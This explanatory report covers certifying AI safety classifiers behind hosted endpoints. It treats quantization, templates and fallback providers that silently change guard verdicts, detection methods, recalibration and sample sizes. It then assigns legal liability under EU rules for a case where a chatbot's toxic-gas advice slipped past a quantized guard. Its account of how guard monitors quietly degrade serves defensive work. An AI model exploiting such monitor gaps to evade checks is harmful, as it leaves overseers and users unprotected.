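A deployer needs to compare verdicts directly, because identifying the model behind an endpoint doesn't establish whether its verdicts agree with those of the intended model. A quantized guard could fail a test on its tokens and still give the right verdict on every text the deployer cares about. If a guard has the right weights but the wrong template, it could misjudge thousands of texts, and a check of its weights wouldn't detect the problem. When verdicts do differ, the deployer can use the other methods to look for the cause.

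Returned scores make this comparison much more sensitive because they can reveal changes that flip no verdicts. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and requested one token with its log-probabilities. They averaged over several requests because server load makes the numbers fluctuate. In controlled tests, the method could detect one extra step of training. Hourly checks of an endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

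They also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. The method can't identify what changed. Two of the providers they contacted replied but wouldn't give details. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned them.

When an endpoint returns only text, the most informative prompts are those on which the model is almost undecided. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that gave more than one answer at temperature zero because two tokens were practically tied. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model starts giving the same answer every time. They sent up to five such prompts to each of 53 endpoints, repeating each prompt three times a day, and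 found eight lasting changes in 23 days. A public notice confirmed that one of these changes occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Prompts that produced ties on one model were no more likely than others to do so on a different model, so an auditor has to find new ones for each model.

A deployer can do the same with a guard by running it on a reference deployment and collecting texts that score close to the threshold. In the earlier quantization example, a text with a margin of 0.10 had a 42% chance of flipping. If flips are independent, the chance that none of 20 such texts flips is less than one in 10,000. If the 20 texts had a margin of 3 instead, almost certainly none would flip.

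This borderline set detects changes well but greatly exaggerates their size, since 42% of its verdicts might flip when only 1 or 2% of ordinary verdicts do. To estimate the effect on users, the deployer also needs a larger set drawn from real traffic. That set should include texts with wide margins, because a wrong template can flip their verdicts too.

The deployer should send both sets to the endpoint and the reference deployment on a fixed schedule and compare individual verdicts as well as totals. The Endpoint Accuracy Index compares only totals. If the endpoint's verdicts change and the reference's don't, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If both change, the deployer should first check its own test software. Running each set several times at the start shows how often each deployment's verdicts vary on the same input.

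A provider may treat requests differently if it recognises them as tests, so the deployer should keep the test texts private and regularly replace some of them. Replacing only part of the set at a time keeps the results comparable. If disagreement rises suddenly on the new texts alone, those texts may just be harder.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a better rule for monitoring a guard's errors as its traffic changes. The system estimates normal error rates from the first 2,000 items, then adds up evidence that errors have become more common. The total falls during normal periods and triggers an alarm only when it passes a limit. The researchers set the limits in advance by simulating 4,000 streams of normal traffic and checking how often they would cause false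 alarms. A deployer could use the same rule for disagreements between an endpoint and a reference deployment. A single unusual day would rarely trigger an alarm, but a small, lasting rise in disagreements eventually would.

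## What would a certificate for a monitor have to cover?

A useful certificate for a monitor would state the monitor's recall and false positive rate, the kind of traffic they were measured on, and the serving setup. If the traffic or the underlying model changes, the false positive rate can rise fivefold or more. Deployers can usually test one reference deployment thoroughly and compare the others with it, which takes much less work than certifying every setup from scratch and still catches severe failures.

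### Three possible scopes

Suppose the shop from the filing-cabinet example wants to promise that its monitor catches at least 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags at most 0.2% of harmless ones. The promise could have a narrow or a wide scope:

| Scope | What the deployer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One exact setup | Test it once on labelled texts | Any change to the setup ends the certificate |
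| A list of setups | Test one fully and compare each of the others with it | Setups outside the list have no certificate |
| Any setup within a measured tolerance | Test one fully, work out the worst case within the tolerance, and check that each new setup stays inside it | Requires scores, and the promise is weaker |

Comparing the accuracy of two setups takes few labels. People only have to label the texts that got different verdicts, because when the verdicts match, both setups are right or both are wrong.

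An exact-setup certificate suits a deployer that runs the guard on its own machines. But customers of a hosted endpoint can't control the hardware or the load, and usually don't know when either changes.

A tolerance certificate uses the margin rule. If no score moves by more than 0.2, only texts that score within 0.2 of the threshold can flip, and the deployer can assume that all of them flip in the worse direction. A sample can show that few scores move further than that, but it can't prove that none do. The method also won't work for a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, since its score can jump from one extreme to the other.

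### Why low false positive rates are delicate

Suppose a guard's scores on harmless texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores on harmful texts follow the same curve with a mean of 4. These scores could be logit gaps, so they can exceed 1. The deployer sets the threshold at 3.09, and then a different setup shifts every score by 0.2:

| | No shift | All scores up by 0.2 | All scores down by 0.2 |
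|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.05% |
| Harmful texts caught | 82% | 87% | 76% |

With a million harmless messages a day, the upward shift would add more than 900 false alarms a day. The downward shift would make the monitor miss another 6% of harmful texts. A certificate covering any uniform shift of up to 0.2 could therefore guarantee only 76% recall and a false positive rate of at most 0.19%.

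The false positive rate nearly doubles because few harmless texts score above 3.09, and almost as many score just below it. The relative increase is smaller at a lower threshold. If the guard flagged 5% of harmless texts, the same upward shift would raise the rate to 7.4%, an increase of about half.

AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and the shift leaves their order unchanged.

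Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same problem in real probes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model underneath it with a related release. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate changed by at least a factor of two. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned Mistral model replaced the base model. Between two later Mistral releases, recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison.

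Those updates changed the model's weights, which is a much bigger change than switching servers. When Shire and Kim only moved a model from one type of GPU to another, the activations changed at 16 of the 17 layers they checked, but the false positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value.

### Recalibrating the threshold

A deployer can correct a uniform shift by recalibrating the threshold for each setup. To do this, the deployer runs a fixed set of harmless texts through the new setup and picks the threshold that flags the intended share. In the example with an upward shift, this would raise the threshold from 3.09 to 3.29 and restore both original rates.

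Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts per probe, which brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. With the same number of prompts and a 0.1% target, it would depend on the single highest score, so a deployer would want at least 10,000 prompts.

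Recalibration can't fix a guard that has become worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. If scores fall only on the harmful texts, recalibrating on harmless texts gives the same threshold as before, and recall stays low. Adjusting the threshold also does little when nearly all of a guard's scores are at 0 or 1, as Na found.

Different models need different thresholds even for the same task. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold between them. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points.

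The harmless texts also have to resemble the deployer's traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that look for jailbreak attempts in a chat model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. With no change to the serving setup, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the chat model. A certificate based on the curated prompts would have understated the false alarms by a factor of two to five.

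Recalibrating on real traffic fixed the false alarms but exposed types of jailbreak that the detectors mostly missed, sometimes despite a high AUROC. A certificate should therefore report recall separately for each important kind of harm.

### How many texts a test needs

If a setup flips none of 3,000 texts drawn at random from traffic, its true flip rate is probably below 0.1%. The limit comes from solving

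(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 3,000 texts without a flip would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. With 300 texts the limit is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. A single flip in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Even a 0.1% limit on the overall flip rate allows large changes in recall or the false positive rate. If 1% of traffic is harmful and every flip changes a harmful text's verdict from unsafe to safe, a flip rate of 0.1% lowers recall by 10 percentage points. If the flips all fall on harmless texts instead, they can double a false positive rate of 0.1%. The deployer should test harmful and harmless texts separately, with enough of each to estimate its flip rate.

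To certify a low false positive rate directly, the deployer needs even more harmless texts. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the certified limit is 0.2%. With 10,000 texts, the guard passes if it flags no more than 12, which has about a 79% chance of happening. These texts must be different from the ones used to set the threshold, because the threshold is already fitted to those.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for a threshold chosen on the same texts used to certify it, but the guarantee is too loose for very low false positive rates. With m independent safe texts, the true false positive rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, that margin is 1.4 percentage points, so a deployer aiming for 0.1% could promise only about 1.5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover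 how many harmful texts the guard misses.

Measuring recall takes a lot of reading because harmful texts are rare. With 500 harmful texts and a recall of 82%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. If 2.7% of traffic is harmful, as in the random Bluesky posts, people would have to read about 18,500 texts to find 500 harmful ones. Reading only what the guard flags would be quicker, but people wouldn't see the harmful texts it missed.

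The share of close calls can differ greatly between datasets. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, reports that 4% of items from the model's own task family had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of items from public datasets, so the same compression method flipped more decisions on the public data. A deployer can compute these margins on its own traffic before changing anything.

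### Testing for equivalence

A test that finds "no significant difference" between two setups doesn't show that they are equivalent, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose the verdicts on four of 200 texts flip, all from right to wrong. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points, but if flips in either direction were equally likely, all four would go that way one time in 16, so the drop isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

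The best way to look for a difference is a paired test, which compares the two setups text by text. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every text on which both setups are right or both are wrong. If the setups are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of the remaining texts. With 20 such texts, chance alone would make the new setup wrong on 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

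Paired tests can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant accuracy drop of 0.3 points in one Llama model after quantizing its key-value cache. Rerunning another Llama model, or changing its engine or hardware, altered the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of test questions, but accuracy didn't fall because the changes cancelled out.

To show equivalence, the deployer first declares how large a difference it would accept. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than that and one to rule out a gain larger than that. The number of texts required is

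n = 6.18 × d / m²,

where m is the largest acceptable difference and d is the share of texts that one setup gets right and the other gets wrong. If 2% of harmful texts flip and the deployer wants recall to stay within one percentage point, it needs about 1,240 harmful texts. Halving the acceptable difference to half a point quadruples that to almost 5,000. These numbers give an 80% chance of passing when the two setups truly have the same recall. If there is a small real difference, the test needs more texts.

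Developers rarely state an acceptable difference in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had done so. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of original and compressed models from public records. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

A deployer that has to explain individual decisions to customers may therefore want a limit on the flip rate as well.

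Kübler and colleagues measured how much a test of borderline cases exaggerates the flip rate. They removed questions whose results never changed across ten slightly randomized runs. The shorter test kept 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit quantization, but the measured flip rate rose from 20.6% to 31.1%.

A deployer can correct for this by weighting the results by share of traffic. Suppose 2% of its traffic scores near the threshold and 40% of those texts flip. They contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall flip rate. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen texts from the other 98% flip, then with 95% confidence that 98% contributes at most 0.1 points more.

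### Certified selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system acts only when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify that such a system is right at least 90% of the time when it acts.

Their method counts the errors in a fresh sample of cases on which the system acted. It grants a certificate only if a system with a true error rate of 10% would be unlikely to make so few. With 95% confidence and no errors at all, 29 cases are enough, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Real systems make some errors, so they need more:

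| True error rate | Groups certified together | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 |
| 5% | 50 | 450 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 |

These sample sizes give each group an 80% chance of earning its certificate. Certifying 50 groups instead of one, such as 50 kinds of policy violation, multiplies the number of samples needed per group by 2.5. An error rate close to the certified limit increases that number far more. A deployer that wants to certify its monitor with few samples should therefore promise a limit noticeably higher than the monitor's actual error rate.

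One of the systems was a moderator that decided which online comments to block automatically. When Priye and colleagues certified it as a whole, it could act on 97% of comments. When they certified five groups separately, it could act on 85%. These certificates cover precision, the share of the moderator's decisions that are correct. A monitor whose blocks are nearly all correct could still have low recall, meaning that it misses most harmful texts.

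The guarantee holds only for the kind of traffic in the certification sample. Priye and colleagues tested this with a model that sorts requests to a virtual assistant by topic. When they raised the share of requests that fitted none of the topics from 6.25% to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%, below the guaranteed 90%. Reweighting the sample to match the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system could then act on only 45.5% of requests.

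Another test kept the requests the same but turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct for this because the requests haven't changed. When 5% of those answers became errors, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system could act on only about half the requests. At 10%, it couldn't be certified at all. A faulty serving setup would cause the same kind of problem, because the verdicts would get worse while the traffic looked ordinary.

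Monitoring was too slow to prevent the damage. When 2.5% of the confident answers became errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs.

### The model that was audited and the model that ships

Companies often evaluate a model at full precision and then release a quantized version. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara (2026) argues that the evaluation applies only to the version tested. He wants evaluations to name the deployed model's precision and configuration, which would take little effort. He also wants them to include open-ended questions in several languages, because short tests of refusals and multiple-choice answers can miss harmful behaviour.

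*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a study of stereotypes in chat models' answers, reports that about one in four open-ended answers from compressed models contained unprompted stereotypes, even though the models passed the standard checks. But that share only varied between 24% and 27% across levels of compression, so it is weak evidence that compression caused the problem.

The study's more detailed results support a narrower claim. Ferrara had models continue articles that opened with a stereotype and counted how often they challenged it. At 4.0 bits per weight or more, the rate stayed between 1.1 points below and 4.4 points above that of the full-precision models. At 2.8 bits or fewer, it fell by 25 to 54 points in all four versions tested. One of the four was a model its developer had trained at one bit, not an ordinary quantized copy. The standard checks did detect some of the damage, as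 small changes in these versions' other behaviours.

Labels such as "4-bit" are also imprecise. In the study, one model labelled 4-bit used an average of 5.2 bits per weight because some parts had higher precision. Its label overstated the compression, whereas the opinion piece states that such labels understate it by a factor of three to 14. A certificate should therefore identify the exact model file as well as its label.

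None of these tests involved a safety classifier, and an article continuation can change in far more ways than a one-word verdict. Ferrara's main argument still applies to safety classifiers, and it covers the template, threshold and engine as well as quantization.

### Is exact-setup testing excessive?

The argument against certifying every exact setup is that flips are usually rare and cause little harm overall. Changing the load alone probably flips well under 1% of verdicts for a guard that answers in one word, and often about as many verdicts flip from safe to unsafe as the reverse. By comparison, the original Llama Guard 4 missed 22% of the harmful requests in one of Red Hat AI's tests. A company with a limited budget might prevent more harm by choosing a better guard or writing a clearer policy than by recertifying the same guard after each software update.

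The argument for testing the exact setup is that even a small flip rate can change many verdicts, and some setups fail badly. At 10 million texts a day, a flip rate of 0.1% changes 10,000 verdicts. Flips that balance overall may also affect some people more than others. Hua and colleagues found that quantization worsened measured bias by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved it by up to 14.1% for others, while the overall scores barely changed.

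The severe failures are the stronger reason to test. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on vLLM, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The same model file did much better with another engine, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. A customer who knew only the model's name and precision would have had no warning of this.

But a short test is enough to find a failure of that size. If recall fell from 80% to 30%, 100 harmful texts would make it obvious. An exact-setup certificate can't rule out rare flips with a test of any reasonable size. After 3,000 texts without a flip, the deployer with 10 million texts a day could still have nearly 10,000 changed verdicts daily.

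The most sensible arrangement is therefore to fully certify one reference deployment, run a paired comparison for every provider, precision and engine the deployer uses, and set a tolerance for changes in load. Testing the exact setup makes sense when a single missed text could cause serious harm or the false positive rate has to be extremely low.

### What to record and when to retest

A certificate should record:

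- the exact model file, identified by a hash, and the precision of its weights, activations and key-value cache
- the engine and its version, the type of GPU, and the batching and padding settings
- the full prompt template, policy and system message, and what happens to texts that are too long
- the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output limit
- how the software computes the score, the threshold, and the texts that set it
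- what the software does when a verdict is missing, and how often that happened in the test
- the provider, the dated model version, and separate results for each permitted fallback
- where the test texts came from, when, in which languages, and who labelled them
- recall for each kind of harm and the false positive rate, with confidence limits
- flips in each direction against the reference deployment, and how often each setup disagrees with itself

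Traffic can change even when the setup doesn't, and a guard's block rate is a poor warning of this because harmful texts that the guard misses look like ordinary passed traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* therefore uses probes on the guard's internal activations to estimate which verdicts are wrong. In tests with Llama Guard 3, its monitor detected all ten new kinds of harmful traffic, but by the first alarm the new material typically made up 11.5% of all texts. Deployers also need to label a random sample of passed texts from time to time.

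| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New guard, new weights, or an update to the model that a probe reads | Recalibrate the threshold and repeat the full test |
| New policy, template or system message | Repeat the full test |
| New precision for weights, activations or cache | Recalibrate, then run a paired comparison on harmful and harmless texts |
| New provider, engine or engine version | Check the template and token counts, then run a paired comparison |
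| New GPU type, kernels or batch settings | Run the texts near the threshold, and do a full comparison if they flip more often than they do between repeat runs |
| New language, customer group or kind of attack | Label a new sample from that traffic, then recalibrate and measure recall again |
| A drift alarm or a jump in missing verdicts | Compare the endpoint with the reference deployment, then label recent texts |
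| No known change at a hosted endpoint | Repeat the comparison on a fixed schedule |

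## Who is responsible when a fallback provider's verdict is wrong?

The chatbot's operator usually bears most of the responsibility, because it decided which fallbacks the system could use. The fallback provider is more to blame if it misdescribed the copy of the classifier it was running, and so is the routing service if it ignored the operator's settings. Few AI-specific rules cover this situation yet. The EU has postponed the most relevant part of its AI Act until December 2027, so for now the outcome depends mainly on contracts and ordinary liability law.

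### One failure, five parties

Suppose the shop from the filing-cabinet example uses an open-weight guard to check its chatbot's replies. The shop reaches the guard through a router and tested it on provider A, which runs it at 16 bits. One evening A fails, and the router sends the shop's requests to provider B, which runs a 4-bit copy. A customer asks how to clear a drain, and the chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. The guard on A would have scored this reply 0.52 and blocked it, because the threshold is 0.5. The copy on B scores it 0.48 and lets it through. The customer follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

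| Party | What it controlled | What it probably knew | What it could have logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard developer | The original weights and their documentation | How the original did in its own tests | Nothing about this request |
| Provider A | Its own servers | That it had an outage | When the outage began and ended |
| Provider B | The precision, engine and template of its copy | That the copy was 4-bit | Which model file and settings gave the verdict |
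| Router | Which provider got the request, within the shop's settings | That A had failed and B had answered | The switch, and the precision B advertised |
| Shop | The choice of guard, the threshold and the permitted fallbacks | That another provider might answer | The reply, the score, the verdict and the provider's name |

None of the five had all the relevant information. B could tell from the model's name that it was running a guard, but it didn't know the shop's threshold or what the shop did with the verdict. The shop knew both but didn't know that B had taken over.

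The shop also can't count on the router to have kept the text. According to OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), the router doesn't store a customer's inputs after sorting them into categories unless the customer has opted in to logging.

### Did the switch make a difference?

A wrong verdict during a fallback doesn't show that the fallback caused the error, because the original guard makes mistakes too. Suppose the original misses 40 of 1,000 harmful replies. The fallback's 4-bit copy catches two of those 40 but misses 12 others, so it misses 50 in total. The original would have caught only 12 of those 50, or 24%. If we know only that the copy answered and missed a harmful reply, the original would probably have missed it too.

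If the shop saved the reply, it can get a much better estimate than the 24% by running the same text through a 16-bit copy. In the drain example that copy returns 0.52, so the switch probably mattered. The shop should still repeat the test under different loads, because a score this close to the threshold might sometimes have fallen below it on A too. If the shop had logged only the word "safe", it would have no text to rerun and only the 24% to rely on.

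The chatbot wrote the dangerous advice before the guard failed to catch it, so the shop and the developer of the chatbot's model would face questions about their responsibility even if the guard had never changed.

### Contract terms

A router's standard terms can put nearly all the risk on its customers. OpenRouter makes each customer "solely responsible" for choosing models, configuring the account and setting up suitable safeguards. It provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs will suit safety-critical or customer-facing uses. It also disclaims liability for the "degradation or modification" of a model connected with a model provider's conduct, which is close to the shop's case.

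If the shop still had a valid claim, it could generally recover at most what it had paid the router in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. A shop that spends $25 a month would be limited to $300. Most disputes go to arbitration instead of court.

If the injured customer sued OpenRouter, the shop might have to cover OpenRouter's legal costs and any damages under the indemnity clause. The terms acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these exclusions and limits.

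A classifier may also run on a hosting company's servers but be sold by another company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that a model on Amazon's hosting service may come with its seller's own licence agreement. AI21 Labs, for example, sells its own models there. A customer with a complaint then has to work out which agreement covers the fault.

These terms divide the costs among the companies that accepted them. They don't establish who was careless, and the customer in hospital never agreed to the router's terms.

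### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The shop's chatbot is neither. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026, but they cover matters such as telling people they are talking to an AI and don't set how accurate a guard must be.

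Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes the new definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Many guards fit that description. A safety component of a product is high-risk only if EU safety laws listed in the Act cover the product and require an outside body to assess it. A guard inside a medical device might meet both conditions, while one in a shop's chatbot wouldn't.

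Even for high-risk systems, the main duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the same dates for the duty to report serious incidents.

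Suppose the shop also builds a tool that ranks job applicants and uses the same guard to catch discriminatory remarks in the tool's assessments. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The shop would therefore be the tool's legal provider, and B would be a supplier. The shop would also be the tool's "deployer" under the Act, because it uses the tool under its own authority.

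As the legal provider, the shop will have to make sure the tool is accurate enough and performs consistently throughout its life. The Act names backup plans as one way to make a system robust, so it doesn't discourage fallbacks. But if the backup guard missed far more discriminatory remarks than the main one, the shop would struggle to show that the tool performs consistently. The shop will also have to test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. Its instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which would likely include a switch to an untested 4-bit guard.

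No rule in the Act explicitly requires the shop to record which provider answered or at what precision. The tool must automatically record events that help to identify risks and major changes, and a fallback is arguably such an event, but the Act's detailed list of required entries covers only certain biometric systems. The shop must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, which excludes B's record of the model file it ran.

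Monitoring after launch is also still required. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and must instead publish guidance by September 2, 2027.

#### When a fallback counts as a substantial modification

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it happens after launch, the legal provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

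*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risks. Whether a particular change is substantial would still depend on the case. Schnurr suggests that official guidelines could set performance thresholds where feasible. For a guard, such a threshold might be the largest acceptable loss of recall.

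Under the definition, if the shop's first assessment covers the 4-bit copy on B as a permitted fallback, a later switch to it is a planned change. A setting that lets the router choose any provider is much harder to assess in advance, because new providers can appear after the assessment.

If the switch was unplanned, B probably isn't legally responsible for the whole tool. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a third party the legal provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system. B only quantized a guard and offered it for sale. It didn't modify the shop's tool and may never have heard of it.

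Schnurr describes a similar difficulty in a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and two others rely on its estimates. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but changes what a given risk score means, so the other two may become less reliable. The overall risks have changed, although perhaps none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification.

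#### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the legal provider needs. Suppliers that publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The guard's developer may be exempt, although published weights don't always come with an open-source licence. B probably isn't exempt, because it sells a service.

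The shop may have no contract with B in which to put these terms. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that a customer who gets a model through a cloud host may have no direct contract with the model's developer. Schnurr also discusses AI agents that contact outside web services while they run. The operators of those services may not know that their services have become part of a high-risk system, and it would be hard to get a written agreement with each. A fallback provider that a router picks during an outage is in a similar position.

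CERRE (2025), the think tank that published both of Schnurr's papers, argues that the Act "barely contemplates" platforms that host many models. The project behind the papers had support or input from companies including Microsoft, which runs such a platform and has an interest in how the EU fills this gap. The gap is still real, because Article 25 assumes that the legal provider knows who its suppliers are.

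### Product liability and negligence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make the shop liable even if it took reasonable care. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, "product" now includes software, and the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to make their national laws comply.

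A chatbot the shop launched in October 2026 would therefore normally stay under the older rules, but a substantial modification could change that. According to DataGuidance, a substantially modified software product counts as newly made available, even if the modification came through an update.

Under the new rules, the shop would probably count as a manufacturer of the chatbot, because the definition includes anyone who has a product made or presents it under their own name. A component also counts as a product, so the maker of a defective guard can be liable too. B might count as the maker of a modified guard if quantizing it was a substantial modification, but that is uncertain. The directive may not cover the guard's developer, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

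When several companies are liable for the same injury, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the customer. The router's $100 minimum cap would therefore matter in a dispute between the shop and the router, but not in the customer's claim under the directive.

The shop might argue that its chatbot was safe at launch and became defective only when the router switched to B's copy. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability for a defect that appeared later, but not if the defect came from software or a related service within its control. The dispute would depend on whether the shop controlled the switch to B. It didn't choose B that evening, but it could have configured the router to exclude B.

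The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. This could help a customer obtain B's records, if B still has them.

In the United States, an injured customer could sue for negligence under state law. A court would ask whether the shop took reasonable care and whether a lack of care caused the injury. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not", so the 24% from the earlier example would not be enough to blame the switch to B. Rerunning the saved reply might provide enough evidence. The shop could also face a claim under consumer law if it advertised that a tested safety system checked every reply.

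### Who ought to bear the responsibility?

The shop is arguably responsible because it knew what the verdicts were for and had a choice. It could have restricted the router to copies it had tested and blocked replies when none was available. It also gained from the fallback, because its chatbot kept serving customers. OpenRouter's terms also assign responsibility this way, although OpenRouter has an obvious interest in doing so.

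This argument is fair only if the shop could find out what it was choosing. A small business may not know that two copies of a guard can differ, and it learns little from testing if B changes the precision a week later. It may also need permission to test its guard with jailbreak prompts, because OpenRouter bans "red teaming", which includes jailbreak attempts, unless the customer has written approval. OpenRouter often takes up to five business days to decide.

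Others would hold B responsible, since only B knew for certain what it was running. Stating the precision in every response would take B almost no effort, whereas an outsider might need hundreds of verdicts to detect quantization and could still be unsure. This argument is persuasive if B concealed or misstated the precision, but much weaker if B clearly labelled the copy as 4-bit, because then B delivered what it offered.

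Making B liable for every harmful text its copy missed could also lead it to stop offering guards, since a company that earns a fraction of a cent per verdict might not risk a large claim over one of them. Schnurr similarly warns that, for high-risk systems, suppliers may withdraw if their duties seem excessive or unclear.

A third position divides responsibility according to what each company could do. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act allocates duties, builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the drain example, B controlled the precision and the shop controlled whether B could answer. The shop and the router could both foresee an outage. B and the router benefited by earning fees, and the shop benefited by staying open. B was best able to report the precision, and the shop to test whether it mattered.

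If five companies share responsibility, each may assume that another is doing the checking, and the injured customer could spend years finding out which company did what. A sensible solution is for the shop to compensate the customer in full and then recover the money from B or the router if either broke a specific promise. The customer dealt only with the shop, and a broken promise about precision is easier to prove than general carelessness.

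Small changes in the facts would shift the blame:

| What happened | Who seems most to blame |
|---|---|
| B labelled its copy as 4-bit, and the shop allowed any provider | The shop |
| B advertised 16 bits but served 4 | B |
| The shop had excluded B, but the router used it anyway | The router |
| The developer claimed without testing that 4-bit copies were equivalent | The developer, and the shop if it could easily have checked |
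| The 16-bit guard would have missed the reply too | Nobody for the switch, but perhaps the shop for its choice of guard |

These are moral judgements, and legal liability may differ. If the router had ignored the shop's settings, it would deserve most of the blame, but its contract might still cap its liability to the shop at $300. A shop that had tested every permitted fallback could be liable for a defective product even if it had done nothing wrong.

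### Terms worth asking for

Whatever the law requires, a deployer can ask a provider or router to:

- state in each response which provider answered, with the exact model file and its precision
- give notice before changing the precision, template or engine
- keep its own record of the serving setup for as long as the deployer keeps its logs
- allow tests with harmful texts and jailbreak attempts without separate approval
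- return an error if no copy on the deployer's approved list is available
- accept a higher liability limit for breaking one of these promises than for an ordinary wrong verdict

A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms, especially with a provider it has no contract with. A router is better placed to negotiate them because it already deals with every provider on its list and could make the first two items a condition of joining. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. These would be more useful for guards if they explicitly covered routers and fallback providers.
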